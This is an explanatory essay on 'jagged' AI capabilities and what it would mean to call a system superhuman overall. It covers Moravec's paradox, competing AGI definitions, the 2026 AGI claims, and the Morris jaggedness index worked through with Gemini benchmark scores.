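# Jagged AI capabilities and whether a system can be called superhuman overall

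## What it means for an AI system's abilities to be jagged

Artificial intelligence systems now far exceed most people at some tasks and fail at others that look easier. Researchers call this jaggedness. A system is jagged when its strengths and weaknesses depart from the human pattern, so that it performs very differently on two tasks that people find about equally hard. The idea matters most when calling such a system "superhuman", because the word suggests one overall level of ability, which a jagged system does not obviously have.

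*Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind paper by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (November 2026), gives an example of jagged abilities. It first notes that large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, had already achieved gold-medal results at the finals of the main university programming contest and produced computer-checked work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Kelly and colleagues then showed models a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many of the mugs in front had no steam rising from them. The answer is four, but models from several companies got it wrong.

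Seeing a pattern in a system's abilities takes several measurements. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items meant to measure one ability. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example of GSM-8K, which has more than eight thousand elementary-school word problems. A capability profile shows a system's scores on many abilities separately, without averaging them. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) reports a measured profile of eight mental abilities. Semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings), language and social cognition were among the strongest. Planning, instrumental reasoning (working out means to an end) and object permanence (understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight) were among the weakest. The order was much the same across AI systems, even though some systems were better overall.

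Comparing a system's profile with human ability requires a human reference, the group of people whose results the system's are measured against. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) name two main candidates, a representative sample of adults and a sample of experts. The choice can change whether a model counts as better than humans at a task, since a model that beats the average adult at contract law may still do worse than every practicing lawyer.

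A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, thinks much of the public disagreement over how good AI is arises because people are judging different systems. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, he sees one group judging by the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode, and another by the newest models inside capable harnesses. Some apparent jaggedness therefore comes from comparing two different systems. For simplicity, Morris and colleagues compare a bare model with unaided people, and they acknowledge that tools could substantially change the performance of both.

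### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged AGI"

The observation is much older than language models. In *Mind Children* (1988), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This remark became known as Moravec's paradox. The essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes the remark and disputes it.

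Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, described such unevenness in the early 1970s, when laboratories attached cameras and robot arms to computers. The computers' reasoning programs worked about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Moravec estimated that the average computer in 1991 was roughly a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about level in narrow areas such as chess or theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world. He attributed the gap to evolution. Natural selection had worked on sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and on abstract thought for perhaps a hundred thousand. People are superb at the older skills but don't notice because everyone has them.

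*Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* offers a simpler explanation that doesn't rely on evolutionary history. It suggests that each kind of task has its own scale of difficulty, spanning many orders of magnitude, and that everything a person would call "easy" to "very difficult" usually falls within about one order of magnitude. For example, people find three symbols easy to manipulate and thirty very hard, but the two tasks are close in difficulty for a computer. If that is right, a machine will spend most of its development either far below or far above the human range on a given scale, and it would be within that range on many scales at once only by coincidence.

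*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that nobody has tested whether the paradox is true. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, but AI researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and mostly leave alone those that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. That leaves the tasks that are hard for one and easy for the other, which would seem to confirm the paradox whether or not it holds for tasks in general. The essay adds that object recognition was a standard example of what machines could not do until a breakthrough around 2012.

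I find no good answer to this objection if the paradox is meant as a law that predicts which tasks will be hard for AI. But the objection doesn't refute the individual gaps. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites that year's AI Index, a survey published at Stanford, which found that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. The objection also applies to newer collections of embarrassing failures. Kelly and colleagues kept a question for their exam only if at least one of five models had missed it at least once in four tries and a failure would look absurd. Their exam can therefore show that such failures exist, but not how common they are among easy tasks in general.

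The word "jagged" entered discussions of AI abilities in September 2023, in a working paper since published in a journal as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes an irregular frontier, with tasks that seem equally difficult to people sometimes lying on opposite sides of it. In an experiment with 758 knowledge workers at a consulting firm, help from AI improved their work on tasks inside the frontier and made it worse on tasks outside it. The experiment measured people working with GPT-4, but the 2023 working paper already used "jagged" for the abilities of AI itself, which does some tasks easily and cannot yet do others that seem about as difficult. The journal version makes the comparison with people explicit, defining jaggedness by how well AI fits different tasks "compared with expectations based on human capabilities".

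On July 25, 2024, Karpathy used the term "jagged intelligence" to describe how the best language models could solve complex math problems yet struggle with "some very dumb problems". His example was a model that answered incorrectly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor and co-author of the consultants paper, replied three minutes later that the paper had already used "jagged frontier", and Karpathy conceded that the phrase might have come from there. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note on the term's origin for the American Dialect Society, reprints the exchange.

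Mollick also applied the word "jagged" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the long-standing goal of a machine with broad, human-like competence. In *On Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2025) proposed the term "jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but unreliable enough that it often takes a human expert to find out where they can be trusted.

AI systems are still called jagged, even though the early examples of their failures no longer hold. The makers of SimpleBench, a set of over 200 everyday-reasoning and trick questions, once claimed that people with no special training, who scored 83.7%, beat every model. That score came from nine participants, and the makers have since removed the claim. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes trying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and judges it "almost" AGI, with gaps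 that are no longer mainly simple errors. Mollick asked the model to recreate a literature course, known for being demanding, that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and found no major mistakes in the site it produced. But the first version was joyless and the model did not notice, a lapse of taste that is harder to score than a counting error.

### Jagged compared with people

Everyone's abilities are uneven, so unevenness alone cannot be what the word means. Morris and colleagues treat jaggedness as a comparison with the human pattern, and some of the consequences are surprising. Take three tests on which people's scores vary equally widely, with invented numbers:

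| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| System A | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| System B | 50 | 50 | 50 |

System A's scores vary widely from test to test, but they are always 20 points above people's, so A is smooth on this definition. System B gets the same score on every test but is jagged, because it is 20 points below people on the first test, level with them on the second and 30 points above them on the third. A system that scored 20 points below people on every test would be as smooth as A. Jaggedness depends on how much the gap between a system and people varies across tests, regardless of whether the system is better or worse. The jaggedness index that Morris and colleagues propose, a single number for this variation, is therefore zero both for a system that is equally better than people at everything and for one that is equally worse.

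The shape of a system's abilities also depends on which people it is compared with. No single person is equally good at everything, so Morris and colleagues compare models with groups. Replacing average adults with experts moves the baseline by different amounts on different tasks. Morris and colleagues also warn that a list of human mental abilities may leave out important skills that humans don't have.

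AI systems are measured against people mostly because people reason about machines by analogy with themselves. The Yale Review's essay observes that one skill often predicts similar skills in humans but not in AI. Someone who passes a bar exam can almost certainly count the mugs on a table, so nobody thinks to check. Tests written for people rely on such unstated assumptions, which don't hold for a jagged system.

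### Three kinds of failure under one name

Writers use "jagged" to mean several different things. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) includes a table that sorts earlier papers by meaning. Three meanings matter here, but only one of them, unevenness between tasks, fits the definition above.

"Jagged" often means unreliable when repeating the same task. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer now and a wrong one a minute later. The word can also mean failing when a task changes slightly. The Yale Review's essay describes a test in which Apple researchers added an irrelevant detail to simple word problems, for instance that five of the kiwis someone had picked were a bit smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans,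 2026) uses the word in this second sense, for a model that is excellent on one prompt and confidently wrong on a very similar one. *Jagged Intelligence*, from the software company Salesforce, uses it for uneven results on problems that count as already solved.

An ordinary benchmark score doesn't distinguish between performance that varies by task, by run, or by wording. If a model scores 50% on a test with fifty reading questions and fifty counting questions, it may have answered all the reading questions correctly and none of the counting ones. It may have an even chance of answering any question correctly each time it is asked. Or it may be able to answer every question in one wording but not in another, and half of the test used the wrong wording. These problems also need different remedies. Asking several times and taking the most common answer helps the model with even chances only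 if its wrong answers vary, and doesn't help the model that cannot count. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) takes the distinction between variation across runs and robustness to changed conditions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers treat them as separate properties.

*Humanity's First Exam* combines all three in one test. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four, each made up of a seed question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, and they scored 100% on families when one success in four tries was enough. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated runs and related variants, the five averaged 85.8%. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2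 Astra, reached 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models scored 80 percentage points lower under the strict standard than under the lenient one. Performance was also uneven between tasks, with 73% of wrong answers coming from visual perception questions.

A system can score high on single attempts but be only modestly reliable over repeated ones, because the probabilities of success multiply. If it is right 97% of the time, independently on each attempt, it gets four in a row right about 89% of the time and a hundred in a row about 5% of the time.

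Researchers usually don't know why a model fails on one input but not on a similar one. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studies this with a small artificial task in which the second step depends on the result of the first. By learning the second step, the network also learned the first, but unevenly, and this unevenness explained some but not all of its later failures. In a large system, researchers rarely know what the intermediate steps are.

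### The two questions that follow

*The Shape of AI* (Mollick, 2025) compares two pictures of AI ability. Tomas Pueyo drew it as a spiky shape that grows until it covers all of human ability, even at its dips. The system would still be jagged then, but few people would care. Colin Fraser drew shapes that extend far beyond human ability in some directions but never cover it in others. Mollick leans toward Fraser's view because a missing ability, such as lasting memory, can hold back everything that depends on it. Whether a system with Fraser's shape is "superhuman" depends on what the speaker means by the word.

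A single score can hide the weaknesses that limit what a system can achieve against people. Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 meters and 8 meters, where long spans are dangerous. The average span is 5 meters, but someone walking across spends 80% of the way on the long ones, so the average the walker experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. If anything over 6 meters is unsafe, the bridge is safe by the engineer's average but unsafe by the walker's. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 meters but leaves their proportions unchanged. Gans's walker meets the long spans only by chance, whereas a human opponent could look for the system's weaknesses.

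A careful judge would first define "superhuman overall", then measure each ability against a stated human reference. The judge would also search for weak points and test the system against an opponent who has a reason to exploit them. It makes sense to combine the scores, or decline to, only after these steps. The last step is to decide which weaknesses would keep the system from a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead in power large enough to achieve complete world domination, and how long those weaknesses are likely to last.

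## Deciding what "superhuman overall" claims

A system is superhuman on a task when it does better than the best human at it. Calling a system superhuman overall is a claim about many tasks together, and it combines performance and breadth, which can vary separately. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, gives pocket calculators as an example of superhuman but narrow machines. The first large language models were general but barely articulate. The possible meanings of "superhuman overall" differ in how much performance and how much breadth they require.

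### Five meanings

Suppose a judge has a list of tasks and a score for the system on each one. In the table below, *s* is the system's score on a task, *h* is the best human score on it, and *p* is one particular person's score. The weight *w* is the task's share of the total importance, so the weights add up to 1.

| Meaning | In words | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | The system beats the best human on every task | *s* > *h* on all tasks |
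| Nearly every task | The system beats the best human on a stated share of tasks, such as 95% | *s* > *h* on at least 95% of tasks |
| Floor | Even the system's worst result is above a stated human percentile, such as the 99th | Lowest percentile in the profile > 99 |
| Average | The system has a higher weighted average than any human | Sum of *w* × *s* > sum of *w* × *p*, for every person |
| Open contest | The system can beat any person or group that competes against it | Chance of winning > 50% against every opponent |

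A system that beats the best human on every listed task also meets the conditions that require it to win on nearly every task, stay above a minimum level on all of them, or have a higher average, however the tasks are weighted. It might still lose an open contest, where human opponents can pool their skills or steer toward a task that isn't on the list. Go programs stronger than any professional have lost to people who found a weakness in their play.

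The best human is usually a different person on each task, which makes "better than any human at nearly everything" ambiguous. Suppose a system scores 90 on each of a hundred tasks, and each task has one specialist who scores 95 on it and 50 on all the others. The system does better than each specialist on 99 of the 100 tasks, but it isn't the best at any of them. The phrase is true if we compare the system with one person at a time, but false if we compare it with the best person at each task.

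### Why some profiles have no order

A judge can rank two capability profiles without further assumptions only if one is at least as high on every task and higher on at least one. If each profile is higher on some tasks, neither is better overall until someone decides how much of one ability is worth how much of another. More precise testing won't settle this, because tests measure performance on each task, not the relative value of different abilities.

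Incomparability becomes more likely as the list of tasks grows. If a system has an independent 95% chance of beating a certain person on each of fifty tasks, it has about an 8% chance of beating that person on all fifty (0.95^50). Each task that a tester adds therefore makes the every-task and floor conditions harder to meet, while it can raise or lower an average.

### One profile under all five meanings

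A z-score measures how far a result lies above or below the average of the human reference, in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's results spread. If adults' results on each task follow a bell curve, a hypothetical system with z-scores of +6 in mathematics, +2 in writing and −2 in computer use does better than about 98% of adults in writing but only about 2% in computer use. Roughly one adult in a billion would score above +6 in mathematics, so for this example the system can count as better than the best human in that subject.

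The system fails the every-task condition, since many people write better than it. It also fails the nearly-every-task condition, because it beats the best human on only one of three tasks. Its lowest score is at about the 2nd percentile, which is below any reasonable floor, including one set at the average adult's level.

With equal weights, the system's average is (6 + 2 − 2) / 3 = +2. That is well above the average person, but to be superhuman overall in the average sense, the system must score above every person. How many people average more than +2 depends on how strongly the three abilities are correlated. If they were perfectly correlated, about one adult in 44 would score that high. If they were unrelated, few people would be strong in all three, and about one adult in 3,800 would, which is still more than a million people worldwide.

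A judge who cares mostly about office work might choose weights of 0.15 for mathematics, 0.15 for writing and 0.7 for computer use. The same scores then average 0.9 + 0.3 − 1.4 = −0.2, slightly below the average person. If computer use has weight *w* and the other two tasks share the rest equally, the average is 4 − 6*w*, which is negative when *w* is more than two thirds.

The choice of task list can have the same effect as the choice of weights. If the tester splits mathematics into 18 branches and the system scores +6 in each, the system beats the best human on 18 of 20 tasks and its equal-weight average rises to +5.4. The system hasn't improved, but it looks far closer to superhuman because the list contains more tasks that it does well.

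The three scores don't settle how the system would do in an open contest. It would probably win a theorem-proving competition. In a contest to run a company, a rival might benefit from the system's poor computer use, or the system might pay someone else to operate the computer.

### Where the published definitions fall

Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence fits the nearly-every-task meaning. *Superintelligence* (2014) applies the word to any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually all" allows a few exceptions, and "greatly" requires a wide margin. The definition doesn't specify which humans, but Bostrom's 1998 essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* compared superintelligence with "the best human brains".

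*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects sample definitions of AGI, including one that allows no exceptions because it requires an AI to perform "all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans". The term more often means matching people than exceeding them, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence.

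The best-known scale that rates performance and generality separately comes from Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system at least the 90th, and an "Exceptional" system at least the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are those who have the skill being tested, so a test of written English counts only people who are fluent in it. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, and a general system at the "Superhuman" level is called an "artificial superintelligence".

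Morris and colleagues decline to specify what share of tasks counts as "most", though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. They also write that a tester can show a system is not an AGI at a given level by identifying tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Taken literally, this means any such failure disqualifies a system, which conflicts with allowing a few failures. The two positions are consistent only if a system may fail at rare or peculiar tasks but not at ordinary ones.

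Another complaint is that the scale has only two degrees of breadth, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes five, based on the range of tasks a system has mastered. Five degrees are more informative for a system partway between narrow and general, but someone still has to decide which degree is broad enough to count as "overall".

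OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to the kinds of work or to their total value. Suppose an economy has nine kinds of work worth $1 billion each and a tenth worth $11 billion. A system that outperforms people at only the first nine does most kinds of work better, but these make up only 45% of the value. Morris and colleagues add that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined economic value. They place the charter's threshold at their "Exceptional" level, below superhuman.

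Mollick's essay calling Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, discussed in the previous section, used a narrower definition. It required an AI to be "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that a person can do with a computer. This leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people, and most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. It also compares the system with experts but allows large gaps. If "most" means more than half, a system could meet the definition while being worse than every expert at 49% of the tasks.

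Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, makes the opposite choice. He defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. The required level is modest, but a system that lacks even one ordinary ability doesn't qualify. The invented system would fail because about 98% of adults use a computer better than it does. It could still pass Mollick's test if it matched most experts at mathematics and writing, since two of the three tasks count as "most". Morris and colleagues, discussing an older version of Legg's definition, note that it leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?".

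Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) turn the floor into an explicit test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory and reasoning. They describe a system that scores above the human median on all ten, and a stronger one that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. They also mention requiring a system to match the best person in the sample on every faculty, but warn that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Even passing that test would not make a system superhuman in the every-task sense, because the best person in a sample of a thousand is rarely the best in the world.

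*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses a stricter kind of floor. It scores each family of abilities by the system's worst result on any of that family's test batteries, and every family's score must pass a threshold. A strong result on one memory test therefore cannot make up for a weak result on another.

| Definition | People compared | Tasks that count | Nearest meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, superintelligence | Humans, by a wide margin | Virtually all domains of interest | Nearly every task |
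| Morris and colleagues, superintelligence | Everyone | Most cognitive tasks | Nearly every task, with a looser share |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks | Floor with exceptions |
| OpenAI's charter, AGI | Humans, unspecified | Most economically valuable work | Nearly every task, or a share of value |
| Mollick, AGI | Most experts | Most intellectual tasks on a computer | Floor with many exceptions |
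| Legg, minimal AGI | Typical people | What people can typically do | Floor at an ordinary level |

None of these definitions relies on an average or an open contest, although the AGI Score, which a later section covers, does use an average. The closest to an open contest is the "Modern Turing Test" proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, which Morris and colleagues also discuss. An AI would receive $100,000 and have several months to turn it into $1 million. The test measures success in a market full of competitors, but an AI could pass it with one profitable strategy.

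### The objection that people are uneven too

A standard that rules out a system for any weakness seems too strict, because no single person is good at everything. If the standard required an above-median score on each of ten unrelated abilities, only one person in 1,024 would pass. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share would be higher, but most people would still fail, and nobody concludes that most people lack general intelligence. Morris and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why they would probably not require success on 100% of tasks.

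The objection that every person would fail the definition works against strict definitions of general intelligence, because people are the standard example of it and a definition that excludes them must be wrong. The objection is much weaker against strict definitions of "superhuman overall", because no person is expected to be superhuman.

Defenders of a strict standard can also reply that human weaknesses are familiar and that other people cover for them. An employer expects a brilliant lawyer to need help with the accounts and hires an accountant. In their later paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues compare AI systems with groups because individuals' abilities are uneven.

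The point about familiarity is the weaker part of this reply. A weakness that surprised people one year may be common knowledge the next, and knowing about it doesn't remove it.

The argument that people can cover for each other is stronger. Suppose one person scores +3 in law and −1 in programming, and a colleague scores the reverse. If each does what they are good at, the pair works at +3 in both. A thousand copies of the invented system would still score −2 in computer use. Mixing different AI systems could help, but the workplace study in the previous section found much the same order of strengths and weaknesses across systems, which limits how much they can cover for one another.

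This reply also raises the standard for AI. If human weaknesses don't count because other people make up for them, a system should be compared with an organized group of people, such as a company. A system could beat every individual on every task and still lose to a company that does more work at once. And if people cover the system's weak points, "superhuman" describes the combined team rather than the system alone.

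### All dimensions or enough of them

Many ordinary words depend on several dimensions, and they combine these dimensions in different ways. The linguist Galit Sassoon, in *A Typology of Multidimensional Adjectives* (2013), contrasts "healthy" with "sick". By default, a person must be healthy in every respect that matters to count as healthy, but needs to be sick in only one respect to count as sick. "Intelligent" belongs to a mixed group, where the context determines whether all the dimensions must reach the standard or only some.

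Sassoon's evidence includes exception phrases such as "healthy except for high blood pressure". This phrase makes sense because calling someone healthy is a claim about every respect of their health, and the exception removes one of them. "Sick except for high blood pressure" sounds strange. "Superhuman" behaves rather like "healthy" here, since "superhuman except for computer use" makes sense. But people also call a system superhuman because of its mathematics alone, which suggests that one outstanding ability can be enough for the word to apply.

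Adding "overall" loosens the requirement. A doctor can call a patient "healthy overall" despite a bad knee. On this reading, a "superhuman overall" system would have to be superhuman on enough dimensions without failing seriously on any. This is close to how Mollick uses "jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman in enough areas to change work and life.

The number of dimensions on which a system must be superhuman to count as "superhuman overall" can't be determined from how people use the term, because it depends on what the claim is for. A company choosing software can ignore weaknesses in tasks it will never assign. Someone asking whether a system could overpower its human opponents can ignore weaknesses less easily, because those opponents may be able to compete where the system is weak. Anyone who calls a system "superhuman except for" some abilities should list the exceptions, so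 that others can judge whether they matter for that purpose.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also told reporters "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves.

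Brockman did not present this as a formal finding. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account of the briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less guarded and declared that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported his statement on September 8. It was his second such declaration that year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The first time, he pointed to the popularity of AI agents, which is evidence of demand more than of ability.

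The AGI Society, which publishes research on the subject, responded two days later with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. It added that no generally accepted test exists, and compared Astra's published results with many tests that researchers have proposed. It also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, came from a more capable internal model, not Astra.

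News reports supplied different versions of the missing definition. Franzen quoted the line in OpenAI's charter about economically valuable work, while Constantin wrote that OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Applying the charter's definition requires evidence about jobs, whereas "generally smarter" doesn't specify any tasks or level of performance.

Brockman and Huang were right under a loose enough definition of AGI, but their claim was not new. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI, because they could do things their makers had not directly trained them to do. The AI researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed a stricter test. They listed ten very different tasks and would count success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited that list in his reply to Huang,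 according to the AGI Society.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows how much the verdict can depend on the definition. It tests a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three did not, and the claim could not be judged under the economic family without data on whether AI was replacing workers. A single author did all the scoring, so the exact tally deserves little weight, but the wider point still holds because the definitions measure different things.

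Commercial interest is a reason for care, since Nvidia sells the chips and OpenAI sells the model. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition isn't false just because its author profits from the verdict, but that this does make it less suitable as a public standard. The paper advises checking which humans a system is compared with, on which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort, because claims that a system is superhuman tend to hide these details.

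Changing only the test conditions, such as the time limit, can reverse a verdict on whether a system is superhuman. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularized the term AGI, told Musser that Astra was faster but did nothing Goertzel couldn't do unaided. A comparison with Goertzel would show no advantage for Astra if time were unlimited, but it might show a large one under a one-hour limit.

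A checkable version of the claim would have to specify all of these. It might read: "Given one hour per task and the same tools, this model and harness beat the best of 1,000 professionals on at least 95% of these 200 tasks, and the remaining tasks are listed below." This claim is much narrower than "AGI has arrived", but another group could repeat the test to check it.

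## Measuring a system's abilities against people

Claiming that a system beats people across a list of tasks requires scores that mean the same thing on every task, and raw scores rarely do. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15 on a mathematics contest and 41% on a set of visual puzzles, but neither score shows how it compares with people. In their January 2026 paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues propose a procedure that puts such results on a common scale based on human performance and then expresses a system's unevenness as a single number. They leave measuring real models to later research.

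### From raw scores to a jaggedness index

The tester first decides what the profile should list. A cognitive framework lists mental abilities such as memory and reasoning. Leading theories of human intelligence have ten to twenty top-level abilities, few enough for a user to take in. But it is unclear whether a model that does well on a memory test will also do well at real work. A framework of practical skills, such as coding or writing, is more useful to someone choosing a model for a job, but the European Commission's list has about 14,000 skills, and any shorter selection is partly arbitrary. A framework of deployed impacts lists the tasks for which people already use AI. It may suit policymakers, but it lags behind what the newest systems can do.

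The framework should fit the claim being tested. A claim about "economically valuable work", as in OpenAI's charter, needs a framework based on skills or impacts, while a cognitive framework, such as the ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues, is a better fit for a claim about general intelligence.

The tester then chooses a human reference and finds that group's average score, *μ*, and standard deviation, *σ*, on each task. If the system scores *x*, its z-score is

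*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

This formula breaks down on tasks that people cannot do at all. If everyone scores zero, *σ* is zero and the z-score has no finite value. A task on which the system is vastly better than people causes a milder problem, because one enormous z-score can swamp all the others. Morris and colleagues therefore clip each z-score at a limit *C*:

*z′* = max(−*C*, min(*C*, *z*))

With *C* = 3, every score above +3 counts as +3 and every score below −3 counts as −3. The clipped scores make up the jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index *J* is their standard deviation across the *N* tasks, where *m* is their mean:

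*J* = √[ (1/*N*) × sum of (*z′* − *m*)² ]

*J* ranges from zero, for a smooth profile, to *C*, when half of the clipped scores are at +*C* and half at −*C*.

### The Gemini example

Morris and colleagues apply the procedure to two Gemini models on two tests. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of colored grids.

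| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, out of 15 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (*z* = +1.99) | 14.25 (*z* = +2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (*z* = −1.02) | 75% (*z* = +0.47) |
| Mean z-score | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| *J* | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that distance is about 3.01, so *J* is 1.50. The newer model has a higher mean and its *J* is 0.60 lower, which Morris and colleagues interpret as Gemini becoming both more capable and less jagged.

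Two tasks are enough to illustrate the method but too few to measure how jagged Gemini is, and Morris and colleagues do not endorse these particular tests. The models are also old. By November 2026 the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to the *Results* page of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test.

The example has another problem, which adding more tasks might not fix. A perfect score is only 2.50 standard deviations above the human average on AIME and 1.57 above it on ARC-AGI-1. A system that made no mistakes on either test would therefore have a *J* of 0.47, and would look somewhat jagged only because the tests have different ceilings. No score on either test can reach the limit of 3, so the clipping has no effect.

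The ceilings also explain part of the fall in *J*. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already so close to full marks on AIME that its successor could gain at most 0.51 standard deviations there. Any larger gain on the visual puzzles would therefore make the profile look smoother. The newer model did improve more at the puzzles, but AIME could measure almost no further progress in mathematics.

### How the tester's choices change the result

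Clipping hides how far a system exceeds people in its strongest areas. If a system has z-scores of +10, +10 and −2, clipping at 3 changes them to +3, +3 and −2. The mean falls from 6 to 1.33, and *J* falls from 5.66 to 2.36. The system then looks the same as one that actually scored +3, +3 and −2, although the difference could matter a great deal to someone worried about its two strengths. Morris and colleagues admit that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile, such as the 99th (a z-score of about 2.3) or the 99.9th (about 3.1). This makes the limit easier to interpret, but clipping still removes any differences above it.

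They also mention the median absolute deviation, the median distance of a set of values from their median, because extreme values affect it less. That also makes it a risky measure of jaggedness. For scores of +10, +10 and −2, the median is 10 and the distances from it are 0, 0 and 12. The median distance is therefore 0, the same as for a perfectly smooth profile, despite the weakness at −2. A tester can avoid both problems by publishing the unclipped scores next to the index.

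The choice of human reference group matters even more. The Gemini example compares the model with contest entrants in mathematics but with people in general on the puzzles, so its two z-scores mean different things. Suppose a sample of ordinary adults took AIME and averaged 1 out of 15, with a standard deviation of 1.5. These numbers are invented but plausible, because the contest is hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score in mathematics would then rise from +1.99 to about +8.1, or to +3 after clipping.

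Extra tests of one ability, such as mathematics, can raise an average, as the previous section showed. They also change *J*. If the tester replaces AIME with five mathematics tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores +1.99 on each, mathematics makes up five sixths of the profile.

| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mean | *J* |
|---|---|---|
| As Morris and colleagues calculate it | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Average adults as the reference in mathematics (invented), clipped at 3 | 0.99 | 2.01 |
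| Five mathematics tests instead of one | 1.49 | 1.12 |

The model's abilities at mathematics and at the puzzles are the same from row to row. Changing the reference makes it look more jagged, while adding tests makes it look smoother. Averaging the five mathematics results into one before calculating *J* would undo the effect of the extra tests, but the tester must first decide that all five measure the same ability.

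Z-scores are easier to understand when converted into percentiles. Morris and colleagues put Gemini 2.5 Pro in roughly the top 3% of experts at mathematics and the bottom 16% of people at visual reasoning, assuming that human scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. Human scores can't follow that curve exactly, because with the averages and standard deviations above, about 6% of people would score over 100% on ARC-AGI-1.

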